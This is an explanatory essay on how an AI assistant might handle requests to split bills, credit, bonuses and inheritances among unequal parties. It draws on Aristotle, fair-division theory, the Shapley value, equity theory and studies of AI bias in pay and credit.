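# How an AI assistant should handle requests to divide shared resources among unequal parties

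## What a request to divide something leaves open

People ask AI assistants to help them divide dinner bills, rent, credit for joint projects, a dead parent's belongings and housework. The arithmetic is rarely hard, but the people involved usually differ in some way that could change the result, and users often don't say whether it should.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rent a holiday house for $1,200. Ana earns $6,000 a month, and Ben and Chloe earn $3,000 each. Ana stays two nights, and the other two stay four. Afterwards, one of them asks an assistant to split the cost fairly. Here are three possible answers.

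| Basis of division | Ana pays | Ben pays | Chloe pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Nights stayed | $240 | $480 | $480 |
| Monthly income | $600 | $300 | $300 |

A basis of division is the fact about the parties that sets their shares. Headcount gives an equal split. Nights and income give proportional splits, in which shares follow a stated measure, so someone who stays twice as many nights pays twice as much under the split by nights. Ana's largest bill is two and a half times her smallest, though every row is calculated correctly. She has an obvious reason to prefer the split by nights, as Ben and Chloe do to prefer the split by income, and all three could honestly call their preferred split fair.

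### The formula and its weights

All three rows come from the same calculation:

share = total × own weight ÷ sum of everyone's weights

For headcount, each person has a weight of 1, and Ana pays 1,200 × 1 ÷ 3 = $400. For nights, the weights are 2, 4 and 4, which add up to 10, so Ana pays 1,200 × 2 ÷ 10 = $240. For income, she pays 1,200 × 6,000 ÷ 12,000 = $600. The shares always add up to the total, and only the ratios between the weights matter, so weights of 2, 1 and 1 would give the same result as the three incomes. The friends' dispute is over the weights, because once they agree on those, they can calculate the shares.

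A compromise still leaves a choice to make. If they divide half the bill by nights and half by income, Ana pays $420 and the others pay $390 each, but somebody had to choose "half". They could instead charge each person a nightly rate in proportion to income. Each person's weight is then nights times income, which comes to 12,000 for each of the three, so everyone owes $400. This is the same as an equal split, but only because of these particular numbers, and it takes account of both nights and income. Two people can therefore agree on $400 for different reasons, and they will find out on the next trip, when Ana stays all four nights and one of them expects her to pay $600.

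Even naming the basis may not settle what each person owes. Suppose the friends had the house for four nights at $300 a night, and they split each night's cost among whoever slept there. Ana pays $100 for each of her two nights, or $200 in all. Ben and Chloe each pay the same $200 for those nights, plus $150 for each of the two nights without her, or $500 in all. This is also a split by use, but Ana pays $40 less than under the one in the table.

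### Aristotle's principle

The idea behind the formula appears in Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which describes a just distribution as one where two people's shares stand in the same ratio as the people themselves. Ben stayed four nights and Ana stayed two, so he pays $480 and she pays $240. Aristotle says quarrels begin when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. Later writers usually condense this into the maxim that we should treat equals equally, and unequals unequally, in proportion to the relevant difference between them.

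Aristotle writes that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that people disagree about what merit is. Supporters of democracy take it to be the status of a free person, supporters of oligarchy take it to be wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy take it to be excellence. The same formula produces very different cities when the democrat gives every free citizen a weight of 1 and the oligarch weights citizens by property.

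The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) describes the maxim as a schema with blanks, so nobody can use it to work out what they are owed until someone decides which features count. In practice, those features must also be measurable on a common scale. Nights and dollars are easy to measure, but if Ben did all the cooking and Chloe planned the trip, someone has to decide how much cooking is worth a night's stay before anyone can apply the formula.

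One might object that a principle this open is no principle at all. For any division whatever there are weights that produce it: just use the shares themselves as the weights. That is true, and it means that the formula alone can't show a split to be fair. The maxim still rules some things out, though. Look at Ben and Chloe in the table. They pay the same as each other in every row, because they do not differ in headcount, nights or income, and anyone who wants Chloe to pay more than Ben has to point to some further difference between them. (Some philosophers go further and hold that equal shares stand until someone justifies unequal ones, which is a stronger claim and needs its own defence.)

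### How the parties can be unequal

In *Fair Distribution*, the economist Hervé Moulin illustrates four differences that might be relevant with a story that goes back to Plato, about one flute and four children. The first child has far fewer toys than the others. The second worked hard to clean and mend the flute. The third child's father owns it. The fourth plays well, and everybody would enjoy the music. Moulin calls these grounds compensation, reward, exogenous rights and fitness, and says that a single case can involve all of them.

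Requests to an assistant involve more kinds of difference than that. Parties can differ in contribution, which is the money, hours or skill they put in, and in use, which is what they took out. The two can easily differ for the same person. For example, a friend who drives everyone to the house and leaves the next morning has contributed a lot and used very little. Moulin warns that contribution can be hard even to define. When people fish in the same lake, one person's catch reduces another's, and there is no clear way to say whose labour produced which fish.

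A party's means are what it can afford, which may differ from what it needs. Ben and Chloe have the same income, but if Ben supports two children on his, he needs more than she does. A need-based split depends on what each party requires, regardless of what each contributed.

A prior claim is a right to a share that exists before anyone asks what is fair, for example under a will, a contract or a statute. If the three friends had signed an agreement in March to pay a third each, Ana's two nights might not matter. The friends may also have different tastes. Chloe might happily pay extra for the bedroom with the sea view, while Ana would hardly notice it.

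Bargaining power is the ability to hold out for more, as when Ana has the only car and the others need a lift home. It affects what people agree to, but few would offer it as a reason why they deserve a larger share. It is not one of Moulin's four grounds, nor is it in the Stanford Encyclopedia's list of accepted reasons for unequal economic shares, which covers need, existing rights, effort and sacrifice, efficiency, and redress for discrimination.

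People can agree that a difference is relevant but disagree about which way it should count. Moulin (2016) writes in *Fair Division of Manna* that differences call for compensation when people are not responsible for them, and for reward or penalty when they are. Suppose Ben earns half of what Ana earns. If he is ill and can't work more, that looks like a reason to go easy on him. If he prefers to work half the week and surf for the rest of it, Ana may feel less generous. The formula uses the same number, $3,000, in both cases, so an assistant that has only that number cannot tell them apart.

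### Goods, burdens and things nobody can cut up

The friends with the holiday house have to divide a bill, which is a burden. Other requests are about dividing a good, such as a bonus or an inheritance. Moulin uses one model for both, in which a fixed amount is shared out and each party has a claim, which is a demand if the thing is good and a liability if it is bad. Aristotle had already connected goods and burdens, since he counts a lesser evil as a good when the alternative is a greater evil.

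The same mathematics can divide both goods and burdens, but the same weights may not suit both. Suppose the three friends win $1,200 in a raffle with a shared ticket. If they divided it in proportion to income, Ana would get $600. Someone who thinks the better-off should pay more of a bill is unlikely to think they should also get more of a prize. To show the same concern for Ben and Chloe, the friends would invert the income weights to 1 to 2 to 2, which gives Ana $240 and the others $480 each.

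It also matters whether people can divide the thing. They can split money to the cent, but not everything divides so easily. *Making the World Fairer* (Shah, 2017) gives the example of two people who want the same diamond, where whoever goes without it will envy the other. The formula awards each of them half the diamond, which doesn't settle who gets it. They can sell it and share the money, draw lots, or let one person keep it and pay the other. With a flute, they could also take turns.

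Many everyday cases mix the two. Shah describes four friends who rent a four-bedroom apartment for $2,800 a month, where one bedroom is clearly the best. If they toss coins for the rooms and pay $700 each, whoever gets the worst room pays as much as the friend in the best one. The rooms are indivisible but the rent isn't, so charging more for the best room can make up for the difference. With the right prices the result is envy-free, meaning nobody prefers another party's bundle (here, a room and its rent) to their own.

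Envy-freeness is one of several formal tests from fair division, a field shared by economics, mathematics and computer science. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, point out that none of these tests is universally accepted and that none can always be met, as the diamond shows. The tests they study also leave out need and merit, which are much of what Ana, Ben and Chloe might argue about.

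### Four everyday cases

Four kinds of request come up in ordinary life, and they tend to raise different inequalities.

- Shared costs, such as rent, bills and trips, usually set use against means.
- Team credit, which includes bonuses, group grades and the order of names on a paper, is mainly about contribution, and the parties often disagree about who did what.
- Inheritances start from prior claims. Need, years spent caring for a parent and attachment to particular objects then complicate them.
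- Chores are a burden that falls on people with different amounts of free time and different dislikes.

Before chat assistants became common, a free website called Spliddit offered tools for roughly these cases. Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist, and Jonathan Goldman, then an undergraduate, launched it in 2014, and Shah worked on it. Users answer different questions in each case. Flatmates divide the total rent among the rooms according to what they think each room is worth. Heirs spread 1,000 points over the items in an estate, counting sentimental value. Housemates report how much more they dislike one chore than another. Collaborators divide 100 points among their colleagues, leaving themselves out, so that nobody can gain credit by misreporting. A fifth tool splits a taxi fare among passengers who get out at different places. By 2017, according to Shah, people had used the site to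 settle more than 35,000 real cases. It went down in 2022, and Procaccia has since announced its return.

A person who opens one of these tools accepts a basis of division, perhaps without noticing. None of the tools' questions, as Shah describes them, concerns anyone's income or need. An assistant instead receives a paragraph of ordinary prose. Han and colleagues explain that this is a large part of its appeal, since people state their preferences in natural language, which standard allocation methods can't process. But the assistant then has to get the basis of division from a hint in the wording, its own guess or a further question.

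How often this happens is uncertain. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of a million conversations sampled from March and April 2026. Relationships made up 12% of those and personal finance 11%. Arguments over housework or a shared bill would probably fall under one or the other, though Anthropic did not count them separately. In many such conversations only one party is present, but occasionally all of them are. Volpe's *The couples using ChatGPT as their therapist* describes a disagreement between Nick Sadler and his wife about whether a free Saturday was open for plans. Sadler added ChatGPT to a group chat with them both and told it to act as a neutral mediator.

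### Four possible responses

An assistant that receives the holiday-house request can respond in four ways. It can apply a rule and answer $400 each. It can show its assumptions by saying that an equal split is $400 each, but that Ana would owe $240 if they split by nights or $600 if they split by income. It can ask a question, such as whether the friends agreed on anything before they booked. Or it can give the arguments for each basis and let the friends choose, without recommending one.

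These responses can be combined, and developers' instructions already combine some of them. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and one of its guidelines, as listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which covers two of the four. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also separates factual questions, on which the assistant should rely on the evidence, from moral ones, on which it should generally give relevant context without taking a stance. In the holiday house example, the request to "split it fairly" involves both kinds of question. How much Ana owes if nights are the basis is a factual question, but whether nights should be the basis is a moral one, if a small one.

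## Equal shares as a default

When nobody has told an assistant which basis to use, it still has to do something, and whatever it does then is its default. The obvious candidate is an equal split. Philosophers who treat equality as the starting point call this the presumption of equality. Applied to a request for a fair split, the argument runs like this:

1. Unequal shares need a reason, and equal shares do not.
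2. The divider knows of no relevant difference between the parties.
3. So the divider should give everyone the same.

Gosepath (2014), in *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, uses the example of a parent cutting a cake for children who each want the largest slice they can get. If no child can give a convincing reason for having more, the slices should be equal. Gosepath applies this presumption of equality only to what remains to be divided after any good reasons for unequal slices have been taken into account.

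### Who has to give a reason

Gosepath compares the presumption of equality to a criminal trial, where the prosecutor has to prove guilt. Stark (2018), in *The Presumption of Equality*, rejects the comparison. A court that presumes innocence is deciding how to treat someone while it lacks the facts, and nobody has to believe that the accused is innocent. Egalitarian philosophers usually make the stronger claim that an equal division is just unless another consideration defeats it. In a trial, the burden also falls on the prosecution because a wrongful conviction does serious harm and the state is far more powerful than the accused. People who presume equality need to explain in a similar way why the burden falls on those who favor unequal shares.

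The natural explanation for starting with equal shares is that people have equal moral worth. Stark replies that equal worth is compatible with many divisions, including giving people what they deserve and even a winner-take-all lottery. If equal worth did require equal shares, equality would be an absolute rule, and no unequal split could be just. But if equal worth doesn't require them, it is no reason to start from equality rather than from another division.

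The dilemma is serious for anyone who holds that equal shares are just in themselves. But an assistant needs equal shares only as a presumption, like those used in court, for deciding what to do while the facts are missing. It can then change its answer when it learns new facts without contradicting itself.

Rabinowicz (2011), in *Presumption of Equality as a Requirement of Fairness*, gives a reason for this kind of equality. He treats unfairness as the distance between the shares people get and the shares they deserve. Suppose Dev and Elif earn $100 for clearing a neighbour's garden. One of them did four-fifths of the work and deserves $80, but the neighbour has no idea which. If each gets $50, both payments are wrong by $30, for a total error of $60, whoever did more. If the neighbour guesses that it was Dev and pays him $80 and Elif $20, the total error is either zero or $120, which averages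 $60. The average error is the same either way, but the equal split avoids the risk of a $120 error.

Rabinowicz proves that equal division of something like money never does worse than any other division, either on average or in the worst case. The proof holds for a family of distance measures, including the simple sum used here. It requires the divider's information to be symmetrical, so that swapping the parties' names would change none of the probabilities. With three or more people and a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, equal division can be strictly better on average too. The result doesn't require the parties to be equally deserving, so the neighbour can sensibly pay $50 each even while knowing for certain that this split is wrong.

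Economists make a similar argument about welfare. Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, cites earlier work showing that equal division maximises expected welfare when people are risk-averse and nobody knows who has which tastes. Risk aversion here means that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. So if Dev and Elif have $50 each, we should expect moving $10 from Elif to Dev to hurt her more than it helps him.

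Neither argument works for everything people might want to divide. Rabinowicz describes two deserving candidates and two scholarships, one better than the other. The only way to treat the candidates equally is to give neither anything, which is worse than giving the better scholarship to the wrong person. He would toss a coin, but he insists that equal chances are not equal treatment, because the outcome is still unequal.

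### Ignorance that a question could cure

The garden example assumes the neighbour has no evidence of who deserves more. Suppose a passer-by saw Dev doing most of the digging, which makes it 70% likely that Dev deserves the $80. Paying him $80 then has an expected error of 0.3 × 120 = $36, against $60 for the equal split. The equal split still has the smaller maximum error, so a very cautious neighbour might stick to it, but that means accepting a probable injustice to Dev to rule out a larger, less likely one to Elif. Gosepath would ask for reasons that everybody could accept before departing from equality. It is doubtful whether one passer-by's word meets that standard, though it is enough on Rabinowicz's measure of expected unfairness.

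Requests to an assistant often contain clues of this sort. When they don't, that may be because the assistant hasn't asked. In Gosepath's example, the children are all in the kitchen and can all argue for a bigger slice, and Rabinowicz assumes that whoever awards the scholarships can't learn more. But when an assistant replies to one flatmate, the others have had no chance to give their reasons, and the assistant could find out more by asking one question. If it hasn't asked, the fact that it knows of no relevant difference is a weak reason to recommend equal shares.

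Gosepath considers some alternatives to equal division for cases where no further reasons are available. One is to decide by chance. Another is to wait to divide anything until somebody gives a reason, but he points out that this leaves everything with whoever already has it. If one friend put the whole dinner on her card, for example, she is out of pocket for as long as the others delay. In a chat, however, the delay may last only until the user replies.

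### Equal amounts of what

Even if everyone accepts the presumption, they still have to decide what to equalise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), egalitarians who want equal shares disagree about whether to equalise resources, opportunities, welfare or something else. People face the same problem in ordinary life when they choose a unit of measurement.

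Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022), in *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, told 200 people about two students, Brian and Max, who received a bonus for completing a set of tasks. Each point was worth 50 cents to Brian and $1 to Max. Some participants read that Brian got 25 points and Max got 15. The rest read about the same award in dollars, $12.50 for Brian and $15 for Max. Participants rated the award on a scale from −50 (extremely unfair to Brian) to +50 (extremely unfair to Max). On average, they rated it as unfair to Max when it was given in points (about +7) and unfair to Brian when it was given in dollars (about −17). In a follow-up with 813 people, showing some of them both figures narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

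People can also equalise the wrong quantity. Yale Daily News describes a one-off game in which players could give away some of their cash and the experimenters multiplied the gift. If gifts are quadrupled, a player with $10 who wants both sides to end up with the same amount should give $2, so that each side has $8. One group of players favoured giving half of their cash whatever the multiplier, which in this case would leave the giver with $5 and the other side with $20.

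If a manager asks an assistant to share out a bonus equally and lists everybody's salary, the assistant could give each person $1,000 or a week's pay. Both splits are equal, but the flat sum favours lower-paid staff and the week's pay favours higher-paid staff.

### Equality as a rule of thumb

An equal split is convenient, whatever its philosophical merits. It requires only the total and the number of people, so nobody has to reveal their income or keep a record of hours, and anyone can check the result.

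People readily turn to equal division when they share a resource. Allison and Messick (1990), in *Social Decision Heuristics in the Use of Shared Resources*, led participants to believe that they were the first of six people to take points from a common pool, and that they might be able to exchange them for cash. Participants could have taken far more than a sixth, but they started from an equal share and adjusted from there. They took least when the pool was easy to divide, the payoffs were low and the last people in line had power over the whole group's outcome. Uncooperative participants took most when the payoffs were high and the pool was hard to divide.

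*Social Decision Heuristics, Role Schemas, and the Consumption of Shared Resources* reports similar experiments. In its first two studies, about 70 to 75% of participants asked for exactly an equal share. But it did not take much to make people abandon this rule. In a third study, the experimenters gave participants arbitrary titles, and those called "supervisor" took significantly more than those called "leader" or "guide".

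### Being seen to be fair

One might take the popularity of equal splits as evidence that people think them fair. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, offer another explanation, which is that people also want to look fair. They study the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In their model, the divider's payoff is

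F(1 − x, m) + t × G(x − ½)

Here x is the fraction given away, so 1 − x is the fraction kept. m is the divider's image in other people's eyes, and t is how much the divider cares about fairness. F increases with both money and image. G is a smooth curve that peaks when x is one half.

Experiments regularly find a cluster of people who give exactly half. Caring about money and fairness alone would not produce this cluster. If fairness follows a smooth curve that peaks at an equal split, a person who gives 49% instead of 50% gains money and sacrifices hardly any fairness, so everyone would give less than half. People's concern for how they look to others can explain the cluster, because anyone who gives slightly less than half risks seeming less fair-minded.

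Andreoni and Bernheim tested this with 120 students, who worked in pairs with $20 to divide. Sometimes chance overrode the divider's decision, and the partner could not tell when this had happened. In one version, an override gave the partner either $1 or $19. When an override was impossible, 69% of dividers split the money equally and 3% gave exactly $1. When the probability of an override was 75%, only 34% split equally and 48% gave exactly $1. So many people probably chose $1 because they wanted their partners to blame chance. In the other version, an override gave the partner either $0 or $20. There, 57% split equally when an override was impossible, and a smaller proportion did so when it was possible.

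A third of the dividers in the $1 version still gave half when they could easily have hidden a smaller gift, so concern for image doesn't fully explain equal splits. The game also divides a windfall between two people with nothing to tell them apart, which is the best possible case for equality. Still, the results suggest that an assistant should be careful about treating silence as agreement. If it proposes an equal split in a group chat and nobody objects, some of the group may be staying quiet to avoid looking petty.

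At work, equal division has much less appeal, even as an ideal. In *Medium of Exchange Matters* (2016), participants in several countries imagined distributing $1 million of unexpected profits among 100 employees. On a nine-point fairness scale, they rated division by contribution 5.16 on average and equal division 2.50. Division by contribution was rated higher in every country.

### Splitting the restaurant bill

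An equal split can also increase the bill. If six people share a bill equally, a diner who orders a dish costing 60 shekels more pays only 10 of the extra 60, and the other five pay the rest. The diner therefore gains by ordering anything they value at more than a sixth of its price. If everybody reasons this way, they all pay for food they would not have bought for themselves.

In an experiment published in 2004, Uri Gneezy, Ernan Haruvy and Hadas Yafe tested whether people behave like this. According to Econlife, they seated strangers at a restaurant in groups of three men and three women. Four groups paid individually, four split the bill equally, and two ate for free. According to Gizmodo, the diners also filled in questionnaires about their emotions, which disguised the purpose of the study. The diners wrote down their orders without discussing them.

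My Money Blog's *Do You Spend More at Restaurants When Splitting The Bill?* reports average orders of 37 shekels per person for diners who paid for themselves, 51 for those who split the bill and 82 for those who ate for free. Splitting the bill raised spending by 38%. In a small follow-up, people who paid a sixth of their own bill ordered about as much as the bill-splitters had, which is consistent with diners ordering more because the food cost them less.

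With only 24 diners under each of the two main payment rules, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Friends might also be more considerate than strangers. But the mechanism applies to anything people can use more of once they know that others will share the cost, such as heating or a shared grocery account. The timing of the request therefore matters. If nobody expected an equal split until it was suggested after the meal, it can't change what anyone ordered. But an equal split that flatmates adopt in January may affect their heating bill for the rest of the winter.

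### When an equal split is a defensible default

The main objection to equal splits is that they can hide unequal work, use or means. If two people share a $600 prize equally after one worked 30 hours and the other 10, the first gets $10 an hour and the second $30. If two flatmates each pay $100 towards a bill, that may be a fifth of what one has left for the month and a fiftieth of what the other has.

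A defender of equal shares can answer that the presumption allows for relevant differences, since anyone who has one can mention it. Equality can also apply to only part of the sum. Under the rule Tesfatsion calls surplus-egalitarianism, the parties first cover everyone's basic needs, then divide the remainder equally. But these answers help only if the disadvantaged person is in the conversation and willing to speak up.

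An equal split is easiest to defend when the stakes are small. It can't overcharge anyone by more than their equal share of the bill, which is $10 when three people share a $30 pizza. The assistant may not need to ask about an error that small. But if the same person is overcharged $10 every week, the total comes to $520 a year.

Splitting equally by default also requires that the parties be similar in whatever ways the request reveals and that they have not already agreed on a different split, since an agreement is itself a reason for that split. Equal shares are a poor default for pay and bonuses, things that can't be divided, and future costs that depend on how much each person uses. They are also a poor default for the holiday house, where asking one question would reveal that Ana left early.

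## Shares in proportion to contribution, as in team credit

People tend to think that a bonus should go mostly to whoever did most to earn it. Dividing by contribution gives each party a share in proportion to what they put in. But contributions can be measured in several ways, which often lead to different shares.

Suppose Asha, Bruno and Carla win $9,000 in a video game contest. Asha wrote the program, Bruno composed the music and Carla drew the artwork, and each worked 40 hours. Bruno's soundtrack won a $3,000 music prize, which it would have won without the others' work. The game won the remaining $6,000. It would have won only $3,000 without Carla's artwork, and her artwork would have won nothing without the game. Asha also paid $200 towards the entry fee and equipment, and Bruno paid $400.

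| Measure of contribution | Asha gets | Bruno gets | Carla gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked (40 each) | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| What each could have won alone ($3,000, $3,000, $0) | $4,500 | $4,500 | $0 |
| What the team would lose without each ($6,000, $3,000, $3,000) | $4,500 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| Money put at risk ($200, $400, $0) | $3,000 | $6,000 | $0 |

Hours are easy to record, but they reward a slow worker more than a fast one. The second measure leaves out Carla's artwork, which doubled the game's prize. The third includes it, but the losses add up to $12,000 because the extra $3,000 that Asha and Carla win together counts once for each of them. There is only $9,000 to share, so each person gets three-quarters of the loss. Bruno could defend the last row by saying that nobody could have entered without his money. But Carla took a risk too, since she would have worked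 40 hours for nothing if they had lost.

### Equity theory and the accountability principle

In 1963 John Stacey Adams proposed equity theory, which tries to explain when people at work feel fairly treated. As Newcastle University's *Equity Theory* describes it, people compare what they put in and get out with what others put in and get out. A distribution is equitable when the ratios match:

Asha's outcomes ÷ Asha's inputs = Bruno's outcomes ÷ Bruno's inputs

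If money is the only outcome and hours are the only input, $3,000 each is equitable, because everyone earns $75 an hour. If Bruno had worked only 20 hours, he would have earned $150 an hour. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) points out that Adams's theory treats this as inequity too, even though Bruno is the one who gains.

VCU's *Equity Theory* lists education and experience as inputs, alongside hours and performance. Asha can therefore accept the ratio and still feel underpaid, because she counts the ten years she spent learning to program as an input and Bruno doesn't. People also tend to overestimate their own contributions. Employees who feel underpaid may work less, ask for a raise, complain or leave, so a manager has practical reasons to care about the ratio. But the theory describes how people react, and it doesn't specify which inputs ought to count.

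In *Fair Shares* (2000), the economist James Konow defends the accountability principle, under which a person's share should vary in proportion to the relevant things they can influence, such as effort, and should not depend on differences they can't influence. This is an ordinary proportional split, except that the weights include only what people can influence.

Konow tested the principle by having pairs of participants prepare letters for mailing, which earned money for a joint account. In one version of the experiment, someone with no stake in the result then divided the money between them. Some pairs earned 50 cents per letter, and their members usually finished different numbers. If one person prepared 12 letters and the other 8, the account held $10, and the principle would give them $6 and $4. In other pairs, both people prepared 10 letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily set different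 rates for them. At 75 cents and 25 cents per letter, the account again held $10, but the principle would give them $5 each.

When only the rates differed, 87.5% of spectators divided the money exactly equally. When the number of letters differed, 45.8% followed the principle exactly, and many others came close. Konow suspected that some of them avoided the exact answer because it looked too obvious on a form that showed how much each person's letters had earned. When a new form left the spectators to work out the amounts, 79.2% followed the principle exactly.

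### The Shapley value

It is easy to see who contributed what to a pile of letters, because each letter adds the same amount whoever else is working. Carla's artwork is different, since it is worth $3,000 alongside Asha's program and nothing without it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, is a way to divide the proceeds when people's contributions depend on one another. It has three steps:

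1. Write down what every possible group within the team could have won by itself.
2. Imagine the members joining one at a time, and credit each of them with the amount by which their arrival raises the total.
3. Do this for every order in which they could join, and average each person's credits.

For the game contest, the first step gives $3,000 for Asha alone, $3,000 for Bruno alone and nothing for Carla alone. Asha and Bruno could win $6,000 together, as could Asha and Carla, but Bruno and Carla could win only $3,000. All three win $9,000. There are six possible orders:

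| Order of joining | Asha's credit | Bruno's credit | Carla's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha, Bruno, Carla | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Asha, Carla, Bruno | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Bruno, Asha, Carla | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Bruno, Carla, Asha | $6,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Carla, Asha, Bruno | $6,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Carla, Bruno, Asha | $6,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$4,500** | **$3,000** | **$1,500** |

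Asha gets more when she joins after Carla, because her program then makes the artwork worth something. This example also has a shortcut. Asha and Bruno each keep the $3,000 they could have won alone, and Asha and Carla evenly split the extra $3,000 they produce together.

The case for the Shapley value rests on four axioms. The shares must add up to the total. Two people who add the same amount to every group must get the same share. Someone who adds nothing to any group must get nothing. If a team wins two prizes, dividing them separately must give the same result as dividing them together. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four, so anyone who accepts the axioms and the figures for each group has to accept the shares.

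The last axiom affects how much Bruno gets. Suppose the team divides prize money according to what it would lose without each person. If they divide the two prizes separately, Bruno gets the whole $3,000 music prize. If they pool the prizes first, he gets $2,250, as in the earlier table, so he loses $750 because of how the team keeps its accounts. Under the Shapley value, he gets $3,000 either way.

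The third axiom is harder to accept. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, told impartial spectators how much each subgroup of a three-person team was worth and asked them to divide the team's total. In one case, the team had $60 and the third member added nothing to any subgroup's worth. The Shapley value would have given the members $30, $30 and $0. In the main version of the experiment, spectators gave them $24.30, $24.36 and $11.34 on average.

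Average choices across all the cases fitted a mixture of about 37% Shapley value and 63% equal split. In Asha's team, that mixture would give her $3,555, Bruno $3,000 and Carla $2,445. Choices were less equal when the story was more concrete. Spectators dividing $900 among three imaginary musicians whose Shapley values were $400, $300 and $200 gave them about $374, $296 and $231.

### Why teams rarely know the figures

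Calculating the Shapley value requires a figure for what each possible combination of team members would achieve, which means seven figures for a team of three and 1,023 for a team of ten. The team usually observes only the result of everyone working together and has to guess the rest. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which deals with teams of AI agents, makes a similar point about the value of a single message. With software, one can go back and run an alternative, but in physical settings one can only predict what would have happened, for example if Asha had entered last month's contest without Carla.

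The guesses can matter a lot. Suppose Carla thinks the game would have won nothing without her artwork, rather than $3,000. Asha and Carla would then share the whole $6,000 equally, and everyone would get $3,000. So $1,500 depends on a judgement that no record of the project can settle. An assistant could invent plausible figures for every group and calculate the shares to the cent, but the result would be no more reliable than the guesses. The method is more useful for showing the team where they disagree.

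### Bonuses and student marks

Managers who divide bonuses usually rely on something they have already recorded, such as sales. Suppose Lena sells $200,000 of software, Marc sells $100,000, and they share a $6,000 bonus. A split in proportion to sales gives Lena $4,000 and Marc $2,000. But if Marc spent much of the year training Lena, some of her sales are partly his work, and the sales figures won't show it. Their manager could divide half the bonus equally and half by sales, which gives Lena $3,500 and Marc $2,500. This makes some allowance for shared work without anyone having to estimate what the training was worth.

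Unlike bonuses, marks for student group work don't come from a fixed total, so a teacher can raise one student's mark without lowering anyone else's. *TRACE* (2025) describes an AI-assisted system that combines a project quality score with a score for each student's relative contribution. The system may apply a floor for students who contribute very little and a cap for those who contribute an unusually large amount.

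A cap might be necessary. Suppose a project earns 70 out of 100, and three students did 50%, 30% and 20% of the work. If the teacher multiplies the group mark by each student's contribution relative to an equal third, the marks are 105, 63 and 42. The first student gets more than full marks, and the third may fail the course even though the project was good.

### Recording who did what, and ranking it

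Research papers commonly give credit in two ways. Author order ranks people, at least in some fields, while a contributor statement records what they did. Many journals use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, which has 14 standard roles. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents its contributor statement as a grid, with a row for each author and columns for roles such as software, supervision and writing the original draft.

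Normally only one person can be first author, but several can have the same role, so a record of roles can credit everyone without ranking their work. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) treats the contribution statements from 117,211 papers as evidence of who took part in each task, not of how much they did, and warns that the statements may reflect negotiation within the team. To rank the contributors, somebody has to decide how much each role counts, for instance whether designing an experiment counts for more than running it.

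The meaning of author order depends on the field. Pei, Yang and Wu explain in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) that economists usually list authors alphabetically. In computer science, the first author is usually the main contributor and the last is the senior supervisor. An assistant that proposes an author order without knowing the field could accidentally give someone too little credit.

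Pei and Wu's team estimated who had written what in 1.6 million papers by tracing custom typesetting commands in the source files to authors who had used them before. In one paper with two authors, they matched 8 commands to one and 40 to the other, which gave estimated shares of one-sixth and five-sixths. Across papers, first authors contributed most and contributions generally declined down the list, though last authors tended to contribute more than those in the middle. First authors focused more on technical sections such as methods and results, and last authors on introductions and discussions. The method measures only writing and probably undercounts people on their first paper, who have no earlier commands to reuse.

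A person's position in the author list can also affect whether an AI model recalls them. According to *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), when GPT-4o correctly recalled at least one author of a paper, it missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5% of the time.

### Work that nobody credits

Neither method helps people who are not named on the paper. Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022), in *Women are credited less in science than men*, used university payroll records to find out who worked in 9,778 research teams, then checked whose names appeared on the teams' articles and patents. Women made up 48.25% of the workforce but 34.85% of those who ever appeared as authors. After adjusting for job title, team, days worked and other factors, women's chance of being named was lower than men's by 13.24% of the average chance for a given article and 58.40% for a given patent.

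Payroll records can't show how much each person contributed, so differences in the work might explain some of the gap. But Ross and colleagues also surveyed 2,660 scientists, and 42.95% of women said that a team had left them off a paper, compared with 37.81% of men. Women were also more likely to say that others had underestimated their contribution (48.97%, compared with 39.13% of men). In interviews and written answers, scientists said that the rules for authorship were often unclear and that senior researchers often decided them. If a team leader gives an assistant a list of contributors, it may be worth asking whether anyone is missing before discussing author order.

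### How AI models assign credit and pay

Models can introduce differences that nobody mentioned. *Acmite* (2026) gives an example where the prompt says Leah and Mark contributed equally to their startup's product and strategy. A reporter then asks which founder was the visionary and which did the supporting work. The model continued the story by praising Leah's "visionary leadership" and Mark's "meticulous attention" to strategy and operations. The reporter's question was leading, but people also ask leading questions about their colleagues.

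The evidence on pay is stronger. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that models recommended salaries $2,408 higher on average when the prompt said the candidate was a man, even with identical qualifications and experience. The gap also appeared when only the candidate's name suggested their gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models usually rated women as more qualified than men but suggested lower pay for them. Giving a model better evidence of who contributed what may therefore not be enough, because it can rate someone as more qualified and still suggest lower pay.

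In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), AI agents worked in pairs on a task where one partner could take more risk than the other. When the agents divided credit or blame for the result, they chose the midpoint in 74% of trials. They took some account of risk, since the partner who had taken more claimed an average of 65.6% of the credit for a success. Still, an assistant with the same habit might suggest equal credit to a team whose members had done very different amounts of work.

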